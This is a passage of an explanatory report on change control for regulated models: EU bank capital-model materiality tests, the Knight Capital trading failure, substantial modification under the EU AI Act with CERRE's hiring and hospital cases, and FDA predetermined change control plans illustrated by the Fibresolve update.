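Some changes fall into one of the first two classes whatever their percentage effect. For example, a change to the definition of default needs approval under the 2014 text, and a change of data source for assigning ratings needs two months' notice. If a bank is unsure which class applies, it has to use the stricter one.

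A hypothetical banking group has €200 billion of risk-weighted exposures for credit risk, of which its mortgage model covers €30 billion. The group plans a change to the model that isn't on either list.

| Mortgage total after the change | Effect on the model's €30 billion | Effect on the group's €200 billion | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| €29.1 billion | Down 3% | Down 0.45% | Notice after |
| €27.6 billion | Down 8% | Down 1.2% | Notice before |
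| €26.7 billion | Down 11% | Down 1.65% | Prior approval |
| €33 billion | Up 10% | Up 1.5% | Notice after |

The second change would reduce the bank's minimum capital by €192 million (8% of €2.4 billion) without needing approval. The third would reduce it by €264 million. It needs approval only because of the group test, since 11% is below the 15% limit for the model.

The size of the portfolio determines which approval test applies first. When a portfolio makes up a tenth of the group's total, a 15% fall in the portfolio equals 1.5% of that total. The 15% test therefore applies first to smaller portfolios, and the 1.5% test to larger ones. If the same group had a small-business model that covered €4 billion, a fall of €0.6 billion would need approval, although the mortgage total could fall by four times as much with only two months' notice. The stricter treatment of small portfolios makes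 some sense, because a 15% fall suggests that the model itself has changed a lot.

The main limitation of the tests, shown in the last row of the table, is that they only count decreases, because their purpose is to stop banks from holding too little capital. A change that makes borrowers look riskier can therefore go ahead and be reported afterwards, even though it could lead the bank to charge them more or turn them away. The calculation also holds the set of loans constant. If a bank loosened its lending cut-off and took on thousands of riskier borrowers, that would probably not count as a change to the ratings model, and the percentage tests would not detect it.

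The regulation forbids a bank from splitting one material change into smaller ones to stay below the limits. For example, two adjustments that each lower the mortgage total by €1.8 billion would each reduce the group's total by 0.9% and require only notification, but together they would reduce it by 1.8% and require approval. A supervisor still has to recognize that two notifications sent months apart are parts of the same change.

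### Why the EU is loosening its rules too

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for the Commission, wants fewer changes to need approval. The EBA's *Final Report on RTS on Assessing Materiality of IRB Model Changes* (2026) sets out a draft revision that mainly shortens the list of changes that need approval whatever their size. The draft keeps all three of the 2014 percentages for changes to models. No adopted version had appeared by early December 2026, so the 2014 percentages still apply.

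The draft would still require approval for a fundamental redesign, such as replacing a simple linear model with a neural network or switching from the bank's own default records to external data. Adding a risk factor, or recalibrating after improving data quality, would need only two months' notice unless the change crossed a percentage limit or fundamentally altered the ranking of borrowers. Each bank would define what counts as a fundamental change in ranking, so supervisors would have to check those definitions.

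One provision worth copying elsewhere requires a bank to give notice before it makes its validation more lenient, for example by removing a test or lowering a pass mark. The bank can make validation stricter immediately and report the change afterwards.

The draft is less convincing on changes that affect several models, because the bank would apply the 1.5% test to each model separately. Suppose the group's total is €200 billion, and one change lowers the totals for three models by €2 billion each. The group's total falls by 3%, twice the limit, but each model accounts for only 1%. If each model covers €30 billion, the fall within each is about 7%, and none of the percentage tests would require approval. The EBA chose this method partly because it is simpler for banks.

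The revision is meant to relieve a bottleneck in prior approval. Industry respondents told the EBA that some approvals by supervisors in the euro area had taken several years. Banks' applications also drove supervisors' priorities, which left less time to investigate models that looked weak. The ECB (2026), the euro area's central bank and main banking supervisor, reported 74 on-site investigations of internal models in 2025, more than 90% of which followed a bank's request to approve a new model or a material change.

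The EBA also considered relying on the percentages alone. It estimated that this would have cut the number of changes classed as material over the previous three years by about 70%, and rejected the idea because it considered that reduction unwarranted. The percentage tests use current data, so they could miss a redesign that might barely change the model's total during a boom but change it greatly in a recession. The EBA acknowledged that even its more moderate revision means supervisors will tolerate more risk.

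The ECB has gone further in speeding up approval. Since 1 October 2026, banks can usually start using a materially changed model shortly after they submit a complete application, provided their internal control function has first confirmed that the model complies with the rules. Until the ECB has inspected the model on site, the bank can't benefit from risk weights below 98% of their current level. In the example, the third change would lower the mortgage total from €30 billion to €26.7 billion, but the 98% floor would hold it at €29.4 billion. The bank's minimum capital would fall by €48 million at first, instead of €264 million.

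This is a good compromise because a bank can use a better model immediately, but gets little of the financial benefit from one that only makes its risks look smaller until the inspection. It protects less against honest mistakes, because the bank's own staff now do the first check, and the floor limits the effect on capital but not on lending decisions. The ECB can still make a bank wait for an investigation in sensitive cases.

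### The UK and Canada

General guidance on model risk in the UK and Canada leaves more to banks' own policies and has no percentage tests. But for the ratings models that determine capital, the UK kept the EU's 1.5%, 15% and 5% tests in its own law after Brexit. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) applies its supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, to banks with permission to use internal models for capital. The PRA expects a bank's policies to cover the approval of models and changes to them, with independent validation in proportion to a model's importance. It also asks banks to consider applying the same framework to complex rule-based methods that materially affect business decisions, even if they aren't models. A UK bank would therefore find it harder than a US bank to exclude a complicated set of cut-offs from its framework.

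Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published its final guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline covers both banks and insurers, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning. It expects people independent of the developers to review models, including modified ones, in a depth that matches each model's risk rating. Canadian banks will therefore have to include language models in their model risk frameworks, while their US competitors may leave them out.

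### Trading systems and the Knight Capital failure

The EU requires investment firms to review every material change to their live algorithmic trading environment before making it, because a bad trading program can lose money in minutes, while a bad lending model does so over years. There is no exemption for changes below a certain value. Under Article 11 of Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, a person designated by senior management must carry out the review, and its depth must be in proportion to the size of the change. The firm must also tell the traders in charge of the algorithm, and its compliance and risk staff, about any change in what its systems do. Article 5 requires records of what each material change to the software was, when it was made, who made it and who approved it.

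The best-known failure of this kind happened at the US broker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what went wrong in an order of October 2013. Knight had written new code so that its customers could take part in a programme for retail investors that the New York Stock Exchange opened that morning. The code went into a router that split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the market.

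The new code replaced an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Knight's developers reused the flag (a marker in an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. This was safe only if every server had the new code. Power Peg had also become more dangerous in 2005, when Knight moved the counter that stopped it from sending child orders once the parent order was complete to another part of the program. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move.

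Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second check. The staged rollout didn't reveal the problem because no customer orders carried the reused flag until 1 August. That morning, seven servers handled those orders correctly, while the eighth started Power Peg and kept sending child orders.

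Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked it to any control that would stop the router.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with billions of dollars in unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million. It needed emergency funding from investors within days and merged with a competitor the following year. The SEC also fined Knight $12 million.

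Knight's attempt to roll back the change made the losses worse. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the reused flag, so those servers started running Power Peg too. Returning to the old code would have been safe only if Knight had also stopped sending the flag.

A review like the one in Article 11 might not have prevented the failure. A senior reviewer who read the proposal in July could have found the new code sound, because the mistake came later, during installation. The reviewer might also have questioned the reuse of the flag or asked why nine-year-old code was still there. A more reliable safeguard would have been for a second person, or a simple program, to compare the code on all eight servers with the version Knight had approved.

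## When does changing a high-risk AI system require a new legal assessment?

Under the EU's AI Act, whoever makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk AI system must assess it again. A change is substantial if the original assessment did not allow for it and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. Unlike the EU's rules for bank capital models, this test contains no percentages. A lower cut-off or a routine retraining may or may not qualify.

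The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems because technical standards were late and the national authorities that will enforce the Act were set up late. For AI in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and access to public benefits, the rules will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, they will start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

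### The test in Article 3(23)

A conformity assessment checks whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, which include risk management, data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The provider, normally the company that developed the system, is responsible for the assessment. For a hiring tool, the provider does the checking itself, with no outside body involved, under *Article 43* of the Act (reproduced by the European Commission).

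The intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, including the context and conditions of use. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the instructions, technical documentation and sales material all help to establish it. For example, a vendor whose brochure advertises a system for ranking applicants for any job has described a broader purpose than one whose manual mentions only applicants for shop assistant jobs.

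Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification. In practice it works as four questions:

1. Is the system high-risk, and is it already on the market or in use? The test covers only changes after that point.
2. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment? If so, it is not a substantial modification.
3. If not, does the change affect the system's compliance with the requirements?
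4. Does the change modify the purpose for which the provider assessed the system?

If the answer to either of the last two questions is yes for an unplanned change, Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, even if the system stays with its current user. The company may not have to repeat every test. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, cites the Commission's general guide to product rules, under which a company need not repeat tests on aspects that the change didn't affect.

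Article 43(4) also has an exception for systems that continue to learn while in use. Changes to these systems don't require a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes this learning as automatic adaptation, so a company whose engineers retrain a model by hand once a year would probably have to rely on the general exemption for planned changes instead.

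Nobody can plan exactly what retraining will do. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) knew of no technique that could limit in advance how far further training changes a model's behaviour, and they doubted that one would arrive soon. But a provider can commit to tests beforehand and release only the retrained models that pass, as some US medical device makers already do.

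Providers also choose how many future changes to cover in the initial assessment. Covering more costs more at first, because the provider has to test more uses and settings, but it reduces later reassessment, some of which falls to customers. The danger is that a provider will list dozens of vague future changes and call them planned. If a provider assesses its own hiring tool, no outsider has to examine that list before the tool goes on sale.

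### When does a change "affect" compliance?

Under the broad wording of Recital 128, any change that "may affect" compliance makes the system a new one. Its examples are a new operating system and a new software architecture. Pacchiardi and colleagues read the definition of substantial modification as referring broadly to a failure to comply. On their reading, a retrained hiring tool that still met every requirement would not count as substantially modified, even if it ranked people very differently.

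Neither reading works well. The broad reading might lead providers to delay useful repairs to avoid a new assessment. The narrow reading is close to circular, because a provider can't know whether a changed system still complies without doing much of the testing that a new assessment involves. It would also require reassessment only for changes that break the rules, which the provider shouldn't release anyway. It would be more workable to ask whether the evidence from the first assessment still describes the changed system.

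The definition covers changes in either direction, unlike the EU's percentage tests for banks. A change that makes a hiring tool fairer could affect compliance as much as one that makes it less fair.

The Commission is supposed to settle some of this in guidelines. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, from the European Office of Cyprus, reproduces the Commission's list of planned documents, which includes guidelines on substantial modification. In May 2026, the Commission released draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, after missing a February deadline, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The guidelines on substantial modification were still pending in June, and no draft appears to have been released by early December.

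CERRE suggests that the criteria in the guidelines should include new functions that bring new or greater risks, and significant effects on performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. It also suggests including lists of changes that do and don't qualify. This would help, but someone would still have to decide how large an effect must be to count as significant.

CERRE's project had support or input from member companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though they are not responsible for the paper. Companies that constantly update their systems would benefit from the paper's recommendation to keep routine changes outside the test. Its hypothetical cases are still useful because several are awkward for companies.

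### Who has to do the new assessment?

Whoever makes the change is responsible for the new assessment. Under Article 25, a retailer that substantially modifies a vendor's hiring tool becomes the provider of the modified tool. The retailer takes on the conformity assessment, the technical documentation and the other duties of a provider, and the vendor stops being the provider of that particular system.

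The vendor must still help the retailer. Since the July amendment, Article 25 has specified that this help includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. A vendor that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. But CERRE finds no direct duty on the retailer to tell the vendor about the modification. The vendor may therefore not know that its help is needed, and the retailer may not realise that it has become a provider.

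A new purpose can have the same effect on a system that wasn't high-risk before. In one of CERRE's examples, a company builds a CV-ranking tool on a general chatbot and becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it hasn't altered the chatbot. The company's status is much less clear if HR staff start using its ordinary AI assistant to compare candidates, because nobody decided to deploy a hiring tool. A chatbot vendor can avoid the duty to help the new provider by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

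Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system that includes procedures for managing modifications. Change control is therefore a legal duty for providers, but they can design most of it themselves. The Act doesn't expressly require a change to be approved by someone other than the person who made it. The amended article lets all providers, particularly smaller companies, scale these procedures to their size, as long as the procedures remain rigorous enough to ensure compliance.

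Article 17 does not cover deployers, the organisations that use a system, so the retailer's HR department could adjust the tool for years without any such procedure, until one of its edits made the retailer a provider.

### A hiring tool, changed in five ways

In CERRE's main case, a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs, the purpose covered by its conformity assessment. The HR department later uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that judges candidates from video recordings.

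CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification, with good reason. The Act lists promotion as a separate high-risk use, and the model has never been tested on attendance data, which could count against employees who were ill. If the video feature inferred candidates' emotions, the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work would probably apply, and no new assessment could make the feature lawful.

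CERRE then gives four variants, each with only one element of change.

Suppose the retailer leaves the tool as it is but uses it for every vacancy, from drivers to accountants. It could argue that it hasn't changed the AI system and that ranking outside applicants is still the same listed use. But the intended purpose includes the specific context of use, and the assessment covered only shop jobs. A model that gives weight to weekend availability might rank accountants badly. CERRE finds this kind of expansion ambiguous. The answer should probably depend on the vendor's documents. If they limit the tool to entry-level jobs, the retailer has at least ignored the vendor's instructions, which the Act requires deployers to follow.

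In the next variant, the HR department regularly retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications. This is ordinary maintenance that uses the same kind of data and keeps the model from slowly going out of date. But retraining can change how the tool treats different groups, even when its overall accuracy stays the same. For example, the tool might have shortlisted 30% of men and 27% of women before retraining, and 32% and 22% afterwards. The women's rate would have fallen from 90% of the men's rate to about 69%.

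If the vendor's assessment had allowed for yearly retraining as long as that ratio stayed above 80%, this model would fall outside the plan, and the retailer would have to reject or reassess it. If the assessment said nothing about retraining, the retailer could avoid reassessment only by arguing that the shift doesn't affect compliance. That would be difficult, because the Act's data rules require providers to look for bias.

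The third variant is closest to the benefits office's problem. The HR department uses the vendor's settings page to change the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off, without new code or data. The vendor built the page, so it must have foreseen that customers would use it. A lower cut-off also sounds harmless because the tool rejects fewer people.

A vendor that provides a slider may not have tested every position on it. If a cut-off of 70 gives recruiters 50 names and a cut-off of 40 gives them 300, they may read only the top of the longer list, and much of the human oversight described in the original assessment won't happen. Changing the weights could do more harm. For instance, extra credit for recent experience would lower the ranking of people who had taken time off to raise children.

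The most sensible dividing line is the range of settings that the vendor tested. A change within that range is planned, but if someone in HR chooses a setting outside it, the retailer could become a provider. Vendors therefore have good reason to lock the settings page to the tested range.

In the last variant, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. Accuracy is one of the Act's requirements, and the old test results are for a model that no longer does the ranking. Both points still apply if the vendor considers the upgrade routine and the new model better. The exception for continuous learning is hard to apply, because the old model hasn't learned anything in use.

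Replacing the model is the strongest of the four cases for a new assessment, unless the original assessment specified the tests that a replacement must pass. A sentence reserving the right to upgrade shouldn't be enough. Because the vendor made the change, it remains the provider and the retailer has nothing to reassess, even though the retailer's shortlists may change immediately.

A vendor may want to try the new model on a tenth of live applicants first. CERRE notes that such a trial could count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. The Act exempts testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows real-world testing of high-risk systems with a registered test plan and the informed consent of the people involved, but job applicants may not feel free to refuse. Rerunning past applications through both models avoids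 testing on live applicants, although it can't show how recruiters would respond to the new rankings.

### A hospital where one update disturbs three other systems

CERRE's second case shows how a change can comply with the Act and still cause trouble elsewhere. A hospital uses four high-risk systems from different vendors:

- System A estimates each patient's risk of death or major complications before surgery.
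- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System C monitors patients on the ward after surgery. It raises the alarm earlier for patients in A's high-risk class and later for the others, to reduce false alarms.
- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from C's estimates.

The vendor of System A recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But Systems B and C may now receive risk ratings that differ from the ones their vendors validated them on.

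Suppose A used to rate 300 of every 1,000 elderly patients as high-risk and now rates 200. The other 100 move to a class for which C alerts a nurse only after a larger change in vital signs. The new ratings may well be more accurate, but C's vendor chose the alarm levels for the old classes. Some of those patients could therefore get help later, although nobody has changed C. C's estimates also feed into D, so the error could affect who leaves hospital early.

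It is hard to say who should reassess what. The Act's definition requires a change to an AI system, and only A changed, in a planned update. Treating the four systems as one larger system would plausibly make the hospital its provider. That would place responsibility where the risk arises, but it would give a hospital the legal duties of a software company because it connected four products that had each passed an assessment. Alternatively, C's vendor could state in its instructions which version of A it had tested C with. The hospital would then know that the update had taken C outside its approved conditions.

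Two other duties may help more than the modification test. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers, which could include notice of updates. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems in use, including their interaction with other AI systems where relevant. But monitoring usually detects a problem only after it has reached patients. The hospital would therefore do better to run C on both the old and the new ratings before it accepts A's update.

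### Does the Act reward leaving old systems alone?

Many high-risk systems will already be in use when the rules start. Article 111 exempts them unless, from that date, they are "subject to significant changes in their designs". One objection is that a company could avoid the Act by never improving its product.

The European Union's July amendment made clear that the exemption covers a type and model of system as well as individual copies. A vendor could lawfully sell one copy of a hiring tool on 1 December 2027 and go on selling the same design for years without a conformity assessment. Suppose the vendor then finds that the tool marks down older applicants, and that a repair would cost €20,000 and full compliance €200,000. If the repair counts as a significant change, the vendor would pay €220,000 to fix the fault and nothing under the Act to leave it alone.

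The vendor would also have a reason to make small adjustments rather than redesign the system, because it could move a cut-off and argue that the design was unchanged. The exemption might therefore encourage the kind of change that is easiest to overlook.

It is also unclear whether a change of purpose ends the exemption. Recital 177 says the exemption ends with a significant change in "design or intended purpose", but Article 111 mentions only design. EU courts use recitals to interpret an article but not to override it, so a retailer that started to use an old, unaltered tool for promotions could reasonably argue that the exemption still applied. The recital also equates a significant change with a substantial modification, which is awkward because an old system may have no initial conformity assessment in which anyone could have planned a change.

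The incentive has limits. Discrimination and data protection law also apply to old systems, so the vendor in the example could still face claims from older applicants. Customers may insist on a compliant product. High-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them, which would include the benefits office's tool if it counts as high-risk. A vendor whose tool depends on a supplier's language model may also be unable to leave the tool unchanged, because suppliers retire old versions of their models.

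The objection is therefore strongest for conventional scoring tools that a private company runs on its own servers, since these can operate unchanged for many years. The exemption is still defensible, because without it companies would have to reassess every existing system by the same date or withdraw it. A fixed end date for private systems, like the one for public authorities, would have kept that benefit and removed most of the incentive to leave faults unfixed.

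### Small changes that add up

Unlike the EU's rules for bank models, the AI Act does not expressly prohibit splitting a large change into small ones. Parliament's negotiating text, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, defined a substantial modification as "a modification or a series of modifications". The final text refers only to "a change".

Suppose the hiring tool shortlists 30% of men and 27% of women, and six updates each lower the women's rate by one percentage point. Together, the updates reduce the women's rate from 90% of the men's to 70%. A provider that compares each version only with the previous one might never find a substantial modification, because each update looks minor. Comparing each version with the one originally assessed would reveal the cumulative change, and the definition of substantial modification does not rule this out. CERRE suggests periodically checking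 whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, but notes that this would add to companies' work.

Canada already combines the two triggers. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a detailed questionnaire, before they launch a system. They must then review and update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. Officials could argue about whether a lower cut-off changes a system's functionality, as lawyers could under the AI Act, but the next scheduled review should pick it up either way. Updating a questionnaire is also much less work than a new conformity assessment, so departments have less reason to insist that a change doesn't count.

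The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of connected products and software, defines substantial modification much as the AI Act does. According to CERRE, the relevant factors in the Commission's draft guidance on this definition are whether a software update creates new ways to attack a product and whether it changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. An update that only closes a security hole would presumably not count as substantial. Similar guidance under the AI Act could let a vendor repair a biased hiring tool without a full reassessment if tests showed no new harm to other groups.

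## Can changes be approved before they are made?

The EU's AI Act exempts changes that a provider planned in its first assessment, but gives little detail on what such a plan should contain. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices may go on sale, has published much more detailed guidance. A company seeking authorisation for a device can include a predetermined change control plan in its application. The plan lists changes the company may want to make later and the tests each must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without asking again.

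Without a plan, the company generally has to submit each significant change and wait for a decision. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) reports that by the end of 2024 the FDA had received 53,315 such submissions for the 1,678 devices on its strictest approval route, or about 32 per device. Most of these devices contain no AI, and a model that improves every few months would add many more submissions.

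Congress gave predetermined change control plans a legal basis in December 2022. The current guidance for AI devices, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely effects. The guidance isn't binding, and companies can still submit changes one at a time. In FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), an official called the plan "a fully optional mechanism".

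### What goes into a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should reach. The previous version of the guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), has the same three parts and recommends a short list of changes specific enough to test. The company should also state how often it expects to update the device and whether the changes will be automatic or manual. If the device will adapt differently to each hospital, the plan should describe what would justify a local change.

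The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the company will carry out each change. It has four components:

- Data management: where new data will come from, how experts will establish the correct diagnosis, and how the company will keep test cases away from the developers.
- Retraining: which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data.
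- Performance evaluation: the measures, statistical tests and pass marks, all fixed in advance.
- Update procedures: how the new version will reach users, what the company will tell them about it, and how it will monitor the results.

The protocol should also require the company to record any failed test and leave out the change that failed. The company may test again only if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable if, say, a file was corrupt, but it could also let the company keep testing until a change passes. Inspectors should therefore read the records of failed tests as closely as those of successful ones.

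The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks, including bias, of each change and then of all the changes together. Two changes that are harmless separately may cause harm together. For example, a company might retrain a model on images from a new scanner and also add the patient's age as an input. If the new images came mostly from a hospital for older people, the model could start to use age as a clue to which scanner took the image.

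### Changes that do not qualify

A plan can't change what a device is for, so a company couldn't use one to turn a lung-scan tool into a test for heart disease. The FDA also thinks it would be too hard to judge in advance most changes to which patients or conditions a device covers. Changes that may qualify include retraining on more data from the same kind of patients, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adding a limited new input such as age.

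Minor changes don't belong in an FDA plan either, because they need no submission. The plan covers only changes that would normally need a full review, whereas IT departments approve standard changes in advance because they are routine.

Before making a change, the company has to check that the plan lists it and that its staff have followed the protocol and met its pass marks. If so, the company documents the change and goes ahead. If the plan doesn't list the change, the ordinary rules determine whether the company needs a new submission. If the plan lists the change but the company departed from the protocol, it will probably need a new submission. A company that releases the change anyway risks having the FDA seize the device or seek an injunction.

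Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission too. This may be the most useful rule, because it stops a company from lowering a pass mark after a disappointing test.

### How many devices have plans?

The published counts conflict. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. But Carvalho and colleagues counted only 15 devices with plans among all 1,016 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of that year. The two counts can't both be right if they use the same definitions. Different ways of searching the FDA's public summaries might explain the gap.

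Both counts are also out of date. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) report in *AEGIS* that more than 1,500 AI devices had been authorised by June 2026, so both counts miss roughly the last 500. The higher count suggests that plans were fairly common among new devices in 2024 but still rare among all devices in use.

### A real update: Fibresolve version 2

Fibresolve is a program that reads chest CT scans and indicates whether a patient has idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. When scans are inconclusive, doctors may have to make the diagnosis by removing a piece of lung, which is risky. The FDA authorised Fibresolve in 2024, together with a change control plan from its maker, IMVARIA.

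Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath). If any of these is missing, the program falls back on version 1.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients. Sensitivity is the share of patients with IPF whom the program flags, and specificity is the share of patients without IPF whom it does not flag.

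| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, 83 patients with IPF | 41.0% (34 patients) | 44.6% (37 patients) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity, 217 patients without IPF | 86.6% (188 patients) | 88.0% (191 patients) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

IMVARIA's protocol had set a non-inferiority margin of 10 percentage points. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new version is worse by at least the margin, and the new version passes if the data rule that out. To measure the uncertainty, the researchers drew 3,000 random samples from the patients and recalculated the differences each time. The resulting 95% interval is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. For sensitivity, the low end of the range is a loss of 1.2 points, well short of the 10-point margin, so version 2 passed, and it passed on specificity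 even more easily.

In this test, "no worse" means less than 10 points worse. Neither interval lies entirely above zero, so the results do not show that version 2 was better. Version 2 found only three more patients with IPF and wrongly flagged only three fewer without it. If the same pattern had held in about twice as many patients, the interval for sensitivity would probably have excluded zero.

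The researchers also report a p-value of 1.00 from a McNemar test, a standard check on paired results. This isn't proof that the two versions are equally accurate, because the test appears to have compared how many patients each version flagged, which has little to do with accuracy. The published percentages imply that each version flagged exactly 63. They also imply that version 2 was right about 8 of the 10 patients on whom the versions disagreed. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 11% of the time. The split is encouraging, but it isn't strong evidence of an improvement.

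### Was it a demanding test?

A 10-point margin is generous for a program that finds 41% of cases. A version that lost all 10 points would find about 26 of the 83 patients with IPF instead of 34. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues explain that the margin was based on the lower end of the uncertainty range for version 1's performance. In the full group, that range for sensitivity started at 31.0%, 10 points below the estimate. With this method, a smaller original study would justify a looser margin because its uncertainty range would be wider, but companies with less evidence should, if anything, have to meet a stricter test.

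As a second safeguard, the protocol required version 2 to meet the targets set for the original device, which were a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. Version 2 met both. The specificity target is stricter than the 10-point margin, because a fall from 86.6% to 77% would be within the margin but below the target.

IMVARIA had used the same 300 patients to test version 1 for its authorisation. Reusing them makes sense because differences in case difficulty do not distort the comparison between versions, and because surgeons had taken lung tissue from 94.7% of these patients, which makes the diagnoses unusually reliable. The developers trained version 2 on other patients.

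But the company already knew how version 1 had performed on this group, and each further version it tests on the same people is another chance to select one that happens to suit them. If a company tested 20 versions that were all exactly as good as the original, some would look better by luck, and it could release the best-looking one. Nothing suggests that IMVARIA did this, and the researchers list the reuse of the group as a limitation. The records are also getting old, since they date from 2005 to 2018. In its guidance, the FDA asks companies how newer data will complement or replace older data, so a version 3 should be tested on new patients.

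At least one author is affiliated with IMVARIA, which benefits from a favourable result, and the full design of version 2 is secret. The authors acknowledge that the improvement isn't statistically significant, but they conclude that age, sex and lung capacity add information beyond the scan. Their data don't establish this. Among patients with well-preserved lung function, each version found only 11.8% of cases, so the new inputs didn't help with the hardest group.

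The FDA had approved the test in advance. IMVARIA then ran it, judged the results and adopted version 2 without needing the FDA to review them first. Outsiders can check the figures only because the authors chose to publish them.

### How small permitted losses add up

Suppose each version of Fibresolve were allowed to be up to 10 points worse than the one before. Version 2 could find 31% of cases and version 3 only 21%. Both updates would pass, but the program would miss about half of the cases that version 1 caught. If the company instead compared every version with version 1, each would have to find at least 31% of cases to pass.

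Each loss would usually be smaller than 10 points, because the test has to rule out a loss that large. With a group the size of Fibresolve's, a version would probably fail if it measured more than about 5 points worse. This limit would slow the decline but not prevent it.

Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), Feng, Emerson and Simon argued that the risk is greater for software because companies can propose updates much more often. They also noted that companies have changed products for reasons unrelated to patients, such as extending a patent or making it harder for competitors to compare their own products.

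In the simulations, a new version qualified if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell by more than 5 points and at least one of them improved. This test is harder than IMVARIA's because it requires some improvement, and Fibresolve version 2 would probably have failed it.

They compared six approval policies, each over 50 simulated runs. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end of two of the simulations. Specificity was within about half a point of these figures.

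| Policy | Proposals that slowly get worse | Proposals that improve, then fall and rise |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | Omitted, since it ends with a useless model | 71.1% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, with a limit on expected bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% |
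| The same, with a limit that loosens after proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Each update qualified on its own, but after two of them both measures were 1.25 points lower. When each version was compared only with the last approved one, about nine updates passed on average and both measures fell by around 7 points.

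The second simulation shows why comparison with the original isn't enough either. The original model was weak, at about 70%. The proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. Since even the declining versions were better than the original, this policy kept approving them and lost part of the earlier gains. Fibresolve could have the same problem. If version 2 really finds 44.6% of cases, a version 3 that found only 35% would still be within 10 points of version 1.

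The last two policies avoid both problems by comparing each new version with every version approved before it. They also account for repeated testing. If a bad version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a company that submits 20 bad versions can expect one to pass. Both policies therefore have an error budget. Each test uses part of it, which makes the next test harder to pass, and the company regains that part after a set number of rounds. Under the second of these policies, the company also gets a larger budget when it proves that a version is better.

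### What strict approval costs

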